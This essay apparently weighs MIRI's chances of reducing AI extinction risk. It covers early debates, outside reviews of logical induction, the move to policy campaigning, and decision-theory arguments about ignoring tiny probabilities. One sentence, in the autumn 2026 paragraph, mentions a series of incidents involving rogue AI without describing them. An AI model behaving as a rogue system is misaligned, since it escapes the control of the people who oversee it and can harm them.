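In 2013 a reader asked what MIRI's "medium" probability of success was based on. Yudkowsky's main reason, in *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, was that almost nobody else was working on the problem, so one more person could add more than in a crowded field. If the problem were an ordinary piece of mathematics, people would expect workshops and researchers to make progress on it, and he saw no reason to expect less because it was important. He defined success as building a safe AI, though he would also be content if others built one using MIRI's work.

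A supporter replied that MIRI could make progress and still fail. It was racing against researchers with the easier task of building AI without making it safe, the supporter argued, so solving 80% of the problem would be worthless if they finished first. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something that looks impossible. He had written a very popular Harry Potter story and used it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought sceptics would also have called impossible. He thought the reasoning that made MIRI look hopeless would have made Google and Apple look hopeless too.

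Shulman disagreed about the companies. He thought a model based on the records of start-ups and the judgement of top investors would have given Apple a medium chance of doing well and a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. Google's founders already had a valuable algorithm when they committed to the company. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky was picking out successes after the fact, and that Yudkowsky's own record included failed projects as well as the Harry Potter story.

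Shulman put MIRI's effect on existential risk below 10%, partly because he expected others to take up the problem. He also thought that MIRI was tiny compared with governments and the rest of AI research, that its approach might prove irrelevant, and that its work might speed up AI. And he was suspicious that Yudkowsky's views on the difficulty of AI, the difficulty of making it safe, the competence of other researchers and the productivity of MIRI's own team all made MIRI more important. If six such questions were independent and equally likely to go either way, the answers to all six would favour MIRI only 1 time in 64. Shulman acknowledged that the questions aren't fully independent, but he still found the coincidence hard to accept.

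They also disagreed about whether MIRI should give a probability at all. Shulman argued that donors needed one because they had other uses for the money, such as building up the wider movement or investing it until better opportunities appeared. Yudkowsky thought it was enough to compare plans and choose the one that attacked the hardest part of the problem without relying on someone else to perform a miracle. He found requests for a probability annoying because any honest answer would make him look arrogant. Salamon sympathised, but thought the estimates were useful to people choosing between several ways of reducing AI risk. Yudkowsky's method can help a donor who has already decided to support work on AI risk, but not one who is choosing between MIRI and a malaria charity.

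Yudkowsky then asked what he would have to achieve to change Shulman's mind. Shulman proposed a jury of AI researchers who would compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of people with similar credentials, if possible without knowing whose work it was. If the jury found MIRI many times more productive, Shulman would accept that he had been badly wrong. Yudkowsky rejected the test because he thought academics were poor judges of any idea that lacked overwhelming evidence, and he didn't expect MIRI to convince them before the end of the world.

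In 2016 Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained that "medium" came from the arguments about Pascal's mugging, where it meant a chance such as 1% or 10%, as opposed to the chance of winning a lottery. He was happy to call the same figures "small" in other contexts. He thought MIRI's chance of ensuring that the first advanced AI designs were easy to make safe was not "stellar", but higher than 1%. Shulman had estimated a slightly different quantity, but both would have accepted a figure of 3%, and much of the quarrel over "medium" was therefore about the word.

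### Two of the open problems

One of MIRI's problems concerned an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI will switch on a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor is equally careful, and takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. If the first AI also reasons in T, it needs to prove statements of the form "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". That looks trivial, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it isn't. For any statement P, and any T that includes basic arithmetic,

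if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The first AI can therefore prove that it should trust the successor about an action only if it can already prove the action is safe. It would have to check every possible action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could instead trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system than T, but that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

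MIRI also worked on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. The definition of pi determines its quadrillionth digit, but someone with no time to calculate it could sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a probability of 100% for everything that follows logically from what one knows, as if people had unlimited time to think.

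In 2015 Soares named five open problems, including logical uncertainty and how to reason about smarter reasoners. He said he would be thrilled with serious progress on any of them within five years. Serious progress on logical uncertainty came about a year later, in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction. MIRI described it as giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures faster than anyone can prove or disprove them.

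The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each contract pays $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true, and fast computer programs trade the contracts while a slower process works through the proofs. The method sets prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If a tenth of statements like "this digit of pi is a 7" were true but their contracts cost 50 cents, a program could keep making money by selling them. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, well before anyone calculates the digits. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

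Soares counted this as serious progress on two of the five problems, and perhaps on a third. A donor who had thought such problems hopeless should have become more optimistic about them. But Soares had both chosen the problems and judged the progress, so the donor also needed an outside opinion.

### The outside reviews

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was close to the jury Shulman had proposed. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI picked five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the results, and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Only Dewey and one of the advisers reviewed logical induction, one of the five results, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

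Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In its summary of the advisers' discussion, it compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The main exception was a paper related to the Löbian obstacle, which concerns getting a system to reason reliably about systems like itself. The reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done it. Most of the advisers doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

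MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for. If that is right, their reaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so donors should hardly change their estimate because of it. But the same prediction implies that a donor couldn't quickly tell whether MIRI was making progress. It also doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy's own staff were still unconvinced after spending much more time on the question.

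Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Karnofsky, by then its executive director, took part in the decision. Open Philanthropy gave something partly because it was uncertain about the assessment. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers with more varied approaches, and wanted to reward MIRI for having described the problem early.

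Open Philanthropy's next grant was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the decision was largely due to one very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The outside academics had not judged logical induction in 2016, so the new review didn't contradict theirs. The review was better evidence of the work's technical quality than of its relevance to safety, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

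### Whether the theory would make AI safer

Dewey discussed the relevance of MIRI's research in 2017, after MIRI had published its work on logical induction. As he understood MIRI's argument, developers will make many mistakes in designing an AI if they lack a satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, and even small mistakes in a very capable AI could be catastrophic. Soares broadly accepted this summary and compared such mistakes to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

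Dewey agreed that people should worry about an advanced AI if nobody could explain what it was doing, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would explain it. He gave the theory roughly a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI, because he knew of no case where a complete theory of this type had helped anyone design or fix a working AI system. Few AI researchers supported the approach. Given both points, he thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers if there was little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to leave the theory little to add. He preferred to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

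He knew that a lack of support could be misleading. He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and that professional philosophers had mostly ignored that advance. He also thought 1% was too low a probability that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was.

Dewey's 10% assumes that MIRI's theory reaches maturity. If the chance of that happening in time was also 10%, the research had a 1% chance of significantly helping, which is close to the lower end of what Soares meant by "medium". This estimate came from a well-informed sceptic, and it is far higher than 10^-65. Dewey was unenthusiastic about expanding the work because he thought other research would achieve more. He still wanted some funding to continue because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect this approach, so a funder could make a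 real difference if the approach turned out to matter.

Logical induction had shown that MIRI could do impressive work, but it had not shown that the work would apply to real AI systems, which Dewey doubted.

### From research to a public campaign

MIRI has changed its main aim several times, as its January 2024 strategy update and its current history describe.

| Period | MIRI's main effort |
|---|---|
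| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | Working out how to make such AI safe |
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | Mathematical theory, and helping the wider field to get started |
| 2017–2020 | A new programme with much more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for more promising plans |
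| Since 2023 | Policy and public communication |

The first row shows that good intentions don't guarantee a positive effect. Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, and the organisation spent its first years pursuing what he later decided was the wrong goal.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He meant the engineering programme, not logical induction. But by January 2024, MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that anyone would make AI safe in time, and acknowledged little progress, "including at MIRI". In a late 2023 poll, most of its researchers expected human-level AI within ten years. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought MIRI's theory least likely to help if such AI came from deep learning.

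As Kaas pointed out about charities in general, failure is weak evidence against a modest chance of success. Suppose a donor in 2013 thought it equally likely that MIRI's research had a 10% chance of success or a 0.1% chance. The research would fail 90% of the time in the first case and 99.9% of the time in the second, so learning that it failed lowers the probability of the first case only from 50% to about 47%. The failure therefore doesn't show that the chance was always negligible, though the donor should still stop paying for a programme that its leaders have given up on.

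Some people thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, argued in a note to the 2024 update that research was still its main strength over the longer term and could help regulators set safety standards. A commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard, as Cotton-Barratt's model would suggest for any problem that has received little effort.

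MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the organisation's top priority, with the aim of securing an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to halt this development. In its current description of itself, MIRI calls extinction the "default outcome" if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

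These statements describe the danger without numbers, and MIRI described its own prospects the same way. In its January update, it said that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. Yudkowsky had recommended this kind of comparison between plans in 2013, but a donor can't use it to decide whether to prefer MIRI to a malaria charity.

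The answer depends on what "very unlikely" means. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. At $5,000 a life, that money could save 1,600 lives through aid, so MIRI would need to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 5 million to save as many present lives in expectation. If policy efforts as a whole have a 1% chance of preventing extinction, MIRI's work in 2026 has to account for only one part in 50,000 of that chance to match aid. If they have a one-in-a-million chance, it has to account for a fifth. Most people would call both chances "very unlikely", but the first is what Soares meant by "medium", and Yudkowsky had told people not to rely on chances like the second.

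### Influence on other people

The campaign depends on changing other people's decisions, and outsiders credited MIRI's earlier work largely for doing that. Open Philanthropy found that MIRI was writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else paid attention to the problem. Informal conversations with MIRI contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk one of its main funding areas. By 2017, according to Dewey, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell had made the problem a central theme of his work. Other researchers were studying questions MIRI had raised about how to make an AI accept correction.

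This influence could easily have mattered more than MIRI's theorems. If even 2% of the roughly 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025 were there because of MIRI, it added about 22 people to the field, compared with the nine core researchers it hoped to have the budget for in 2016. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 2%, 0.2% or 20%. Some of these people would have become interested anyway as AI improved, and some may have read work that MIRI inspired without ever hearing of MIRI.

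The figure could even be negative. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of describing the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. A full count would subtract the researchers MIRI put off, who are even harder to identify than the ones it recruited.

The same difficulty applies to MIRI's recent work. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but acknowledged that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action. MIRI staff have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting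 people keep using current, safe systems. The draft would save time, but only if governments decided to negotiate.

Donors have responded more clearly than governments. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its winter appeal raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, and that MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. These donations are good evidence that some donors believe in the campaign, but much weaker evidence that it is working.

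In autumn 2026 MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It mentioned Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents involving rogue AI. Shulman had predicted in 2013 that attention would grow in this way. To the extent that he was right, the conversation would have begun without MIRI. But MIRI's two decades of warnings may still have affected how people understood these events and whether they considered a halt.

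MIRI has said it needs someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work. Experiments could show whether a particular message changes people's minds. It would be much harder to find out whether a government that agreed to a halt would have done so anyway.

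## Whether a truly tiny probability may be ignored

Suppose a donor accepts that a gift has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 lives, and so saves 10,000 lives in expectation. They may still refuse to give because they think nobody has to care about a chance that small. Philosophers call this small-probability discounting, which means treating every probability below some threshold as zero.

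The rule dates back at least to 1714, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in a letter. According to Harris, the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, because most people ignore that chance. Condorcet argued similarly for 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the rule today, lets each person choose a threshold within reason. Yudkowsky also refused to plan a life around a 1-in-10,000 chance, but his reason was that a better project ought to exist, which doesn't help a donor who can't find one.

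### Arguments for a cut-off

Monton starts from a standard defence of maximising expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run. If someone takes the same gamble often enough, their average winnings will almost certainly be close to its expected value. But a person who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every second would wait about 32,000 years, on average, for a win. People live only once, and too briefly for their results to average out, so Monton sees no reason for them to accept such gambles.

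Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, grants that ignoring tiny probabilities may be right for someone looking after their own life. He replies that moral decisions are different, because countless people make them and the state of the world depends on them all. If everyone maximises expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter, and the reply is weaker when the gambles aren't independent. If a million donors fund the same line of research and it proves irrelevant to the danger, all their gambles fail together.

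Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, argues that any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error, because nobody can work out probabilities with perfect precision. With that margin, the rule that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero becomes a rule that we may ignore outcomes with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin too, which would let us ignore outcomes with a probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes. He also notes that Smith seems to prefer a version that sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite. A donor with finitely many outcomes to consider couldn't use that version to ignore any of them.

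Intuition probably persuades more people than either argument. It is hard to believe that anyone should let a person die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. But people also ignore much larger chances. In studies that Wilkinson cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

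Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more modest case. It argues that our evidence about very unlikely outcomes is usually too coarse to support a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round down to zero. The argument suits a guess such as Matthews's 10^-17 better than a voter's one in 10 million, which comes from counting votes. But, as with Matthews's figures, a donor who is unsure whether the probability is 10^-12 or zero still needs a further reason to choose zero. One possible reason is that unnoticed chances in the opposite direction offset the one the donor is considering, as Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose for the mugger in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*.

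### Small outcomes and small differences

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain that a rule for ignoring outcomes below a threshold probability fails because its verdicts depend on how finely outcomes are divided. An even chance of ten more happy years can be described as one outcome with a probability of 50%, or as a vast number of slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold. Anyone who ignores all of these must treat the ten years as worthless. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories which ignore improbable states also depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

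Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring both ends, say the worst and best 1 in 10,000, except to break ties. They call this tail discounting. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) examines whether discounting undermines the case for protecting the far future. As Harris summarises her argument, human extinction isn't at either end of the range, because neither a better outcome nor a worse one, in which suffering outweighs everything good in the world, is extremely unlikely. A donor who ignores only the ends still has to count extinction, so tail discounting gives a critic of MIRI little help.

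An organisation can have an efficacy of one in a billion even when neither extinction nor survival is very improbable. Harris, summarising an earlier paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, explains that the tiny number is a difference between two ordinary probabilities. To dismiss the organisation, a critic therefore needs a rule that ignores small differences in probability.

A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities goes wrong when people act together. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe and needs equal gifts from 1,000 donors. Each gift accounts for a thousandth of that 1%, or 1 in 100,000. If every donor ignores changes in probability smaller than 1 in 10,000, none of them gives, and a project that would have saved 80 million people alive today, in expectation, doesn't happen. If the same project had needed only 50 donors, each gift would have accounted for 1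 in 5,000, and each donor would have had a reason to give.

Kosonen imagines an asteroid on course for Earth and a stock of cheap defences, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of working. Launching 100,000 of them would have a more than 99% chance of stopping the asteroid, but someone who ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would launch none. She argues that, plausibly, we should ask whether the group as a whole has a worthwhile chance of making a difference, and should treat donations to prevent extinction the same way.

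A commenter on Harris's summary objected that a donor can choose only whether to give, not what the group does, so the group's chance isn't a feature of either option. Kosonen discusses two ways around this objection. Rule utilitarians follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, and a rule of ignoring small differences would have bad results. Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. The commenter wasn't convinced by the first, since other people won't adopt a rule because one donor does, and doubted that the second makes enough difference unless the universe contains a great many similar agents. But if the commenter is right, discounting is harder to defend, because the 1,000 donors can then avoid their bad result only by counting small differences.

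Another reply is to add up the probabilities from one person's choices over a lifetime, as with the pedestrian who crosses the road carelessly every day. If each of a donor's gifts adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of averting catastrophe, 40 gifts add 1 in 2,500, which is above Buffon's threshold. If each gift adds 1 in 10 billion, 40 gifts add only 1 in 250 million, which is far below it.

Considering the donors as a group also shows how they differ from the mugger's victim. A thousand gifts to the project add up to a 1% chance of averting catastrophe, but a thousand people handing their wallets to the mugger would not make him any more likely to have magical powers.

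Ignoring small differences causes trouble even for a person acting alone. Imagine a wheel with 10,000 equally likely slots, numbered from 1 to 10,000, where each number is how many lives are saved if the wheel lands there. For a dollar, an operator will raise every number by one, except that the 10,000 drops to 1. Someone who ignores 1-in-10,000 chances will disregard the slot that drops and pay for the improvement in the others. After 10,000 such offers, they have spent $10,000 and every slot is back at its original number. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) proves that, under very weak assumptions, a fully general rule against letting small differences decide a choice always leads to circular preferences.

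### Ignoring the largest futures

A donor might also dismiss space settlement and digital minds as too unlikely to count, which could shrink the stakes. Kosonen thinks that would be overconfident, but she also works out the results without them. She compares gifts of $10,000 and assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who live for 80 years each. A gift of that size to the Against Malaria Foundation would save 2.5 lives. The last two columns of the table follow from her figures.

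| Use of $10,000 | Cut in the risk of extinction this century | Future lives needed to match 2.5 lives | How long humanity must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | a few centuries |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | about 900,000 years |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 80,000 trillion | about 600 million years |

If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% in every century, as in Thorstad's calculation, surviving this century would be worth about five centuries of human life. That is enough to justify funding AI safety but far too little to justify funding the other two. A donor can therefore ignore every exotic future and still prefer AI safety to malaria nets, provided that the assumptions in the first row are right. These are that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that $1 billion would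 remove a hundredth of that risk. The 0.1% is cautious, since the median expert estimate is 5%, but nobody has measured how much of the risk $1 billion would remove.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas also pose a puzzle for any view about small probabilities. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him 10 years with a probability of 0.999. Next he offers 100 years at 0.999^2, then 1,000 years at 0.999^3, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

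| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but a man who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- accept the last ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless;
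- refuse some trade along the way, however many years it adds, which they call timid;
- give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Someone who uses Buffon's threshold is timid. They accept 9,205 trades and refuse the next one, which would take the chance of success just below 1 in 10,000. The ticket they hold by then already fails about 9,999 times in 10,000, so they are still relying on a long shot. They turn down ten times as many years only to avoid reducing a very small chance by a thousandth.

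Timidity looks no better when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999, which is clearly better. The next version has the same failure rate but saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives, or none if it fails. A theory that is timid at this point ranks the original machine at least as high, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%.

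### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson would accept the last ticket, at least when the prize is other people's lives. He defends fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, a large enough good at that probability is better. His example is a donor with $2,000. Spending the money on bednets will certainly save one person from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson favours it too, and would still do so if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

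He wants to reach this conclusion without assuming that we should maximise expected value. One of his arguments uses a chain of trades like the devil's. A commenter on *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* objected that the argument's premise is stronger than it looks, because the same proportional loss of probability has to be acceptable at every step. If people would give up a quarter of the remaining chance at first, then only a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the chain would never take them below one half. But this is still timidity, because they would have to refuse even the smallest step across one half, whatever the reward.

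His more original argument is against theories that avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good the world can be. On such a theory, saving a life today adds less if the ancient Egyptians lived well, because the world is then closer to the limit. A donor might therefore have to find out how well the Egyptians lived before choosing a charity.

Someone who rejects fanaticism without setting a limit has a subtler problem. Such a person might prefer a safe option that saves one life to a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit, however large the benefit is, while also being unsure how much good there was in ancient Egypt. For any target for the total good in the world, the one life makes the difference only if everything else falls short of the target by less than one life. If the uncertainty is wide enough, that is less likely than the gamble paying off when everything else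 falls short. With a large enough prize, the risky option then has a better chance of reaching each target.

The principle of stochastic dominance, which very few decision theorists reject, implies that an option like that must be better. For a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the argument works if the curve's width is at least a million lives (one life divided by a probability of one in a million). So uncertainty about Egypt, which nobody can now affect, reverses the choice.

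Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. If this person could learn through research exactly how good life there was, they would return to the safe option whatever the answer. Until they do the research, they must choose the risky option, even though they already know that any answer would make them switch.

This is awkward for a critic who rejects long shots on principle, but it depends on the uncertainty having a particular shape. Such shapes also cause problems for expected value. A Cauchy distribution, for example, has no expected value, because its tails are too heavy for the sum to converge. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind for the value of humanity's future. If so, expected value alone would never rank one option above another.

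### Objections to fanaticism, and bounded utility

Reckless theories have trouble with the St Petersburg game, which gives a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. The gamble is better than any prize it could pay, so a winner would always trade the prize for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected values, leads to some gamble like this. Tarsney describes a series of trades in which a fanatic who follows these preferences ends up with a worse gamble than one they could have kept.

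Fanatics also have to prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia and are nearly certain that infinite benefits are impossible. These descendants still spend almost everything on research into infinite benefits, and continue for as long as they have any doubt.

Bounded utility avoids both results. It keeps the rule of multiplying values by probabilities, but lets the value of extra lives level off towards a maximum. For example, let saving n lives be worth

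n / (n + K), with K = 10^15.

While the number of lives saved, n, is far below K, saving twice as many is almost exactly twice as good, but the value stays below 1 however large n becomes. Saving one life for certain is worth about 10^-15, so no prize with a probability below that can outweigh it. The mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, and there is no sudden cut-off for the devil to exploit. De Blanc's proof about expected values that fail to converge is a separate reason to want a limit on value.

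The drawback of a limit on value is extreme caution about very good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider a coin toss that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years are already close to the maximum value, raising the prize to 10^80 years would add almost nothing, so it wouldn't be worth one extra second of misery on tails. A limit also doesn't always favour aid over long shots. Tarsney points out that if humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is already near the maximum. Saving one more person then adds very little, and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may add more.

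Tarsney holds that rational people may have bounded utilities, or may leave some of these choices unranked, but may not be fanatics without limit or ignore small differences in every case. He also argues that the choice of theory matters less in practice than it seems, because everyone is very unsure how much good and bad the rest of the universe contains. Given that uncertainty, the reasoning Wilkinson applied to Egypt implies that a long shot with a big enough prize beats a safe option if its probability exceeds roughly the number of lives the safe option saves, divided by the spread of the uncertainty. If the spread is a billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough to compete with saving one life.

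He thinks the spread is much wider once past animals count. This assumes that all lives count equally wherever they occur, that their values can be added together, and that the uncertainty has heavy tails. By his figures, spending $3,500 on existential risk work, the amount that would save one life through aid, has a chance of between about 10^-15 and 3.5 × 10^-12 of securing a vast future. The threshold he calculates falls within this range, though he expects careful analysis to favour existential risk work.

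### Where the theories disagree about a gift

When only present lives count, the break-even efficacy for a $1,000 gift under expected value is 2.5 × 10^-11. Bounded utility with K at 10^15 gives nearly the same answer, because 8 billion lives are far below K. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 for each gift rules out gifts that both methods favour, across a four-million-fold range of efficacy. If the cut-off applies to the organisation's whole programme instead, the results differ only for programmes with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

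| What the estimate covers | Chance of making the difference | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's work as a whole, Soares in 2016 | above 1% | yes |
| Wiblin's five researchers together, 2015 | 1 in 3,300 | yes |
| One of those five | 1 in 17,000 | no |
| $1 billion for AI safety, Kosonen | 1 in 100,000 | no |
| $1,000 at Salamon's rate, 2009 | 1 in 1 million | no |
| $10,000 for AI safety, Kosonen | 1 in 10 billion | no |

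Soares's figure exceeds every threshold mentioned above. Wiblin's researchers pass if the rule is applied to them as a group, but not if it is applied to each researcher separately. Salamon gave the work as a whole a 7.7% chance, so her estimate is in the disputed range only if the rule is applied to each gift separately, as it was for the 1,000 donors.

Kosonen's $1 billion is a harder case because it already covers a very large group of donors. Its chance of averting catastrophe is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If only present lives count, the theories still agree, because the money would save more lives in expectation through aid (200,000) than through AI safety (80,000). They disagree once future lives count. With the experts' 5% in place of her 0.1%, the chance would be 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

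Expected value and bounded utility give different answers at much lower figures. With 10^52 lives at stake, a $1,000 gift is worth making under expected value at any efficacy down to 2 × 10^-53, but under bounded utility with the same K only down to 2 × 10^-16. Matthews's unsupported figure of 10^-17 lies between these two thresholds. Tarsney's lowest figure is just above the bounded-utility threshold but would fall below it if K were ten times smaller, and nobody has found a principled way to choose K.
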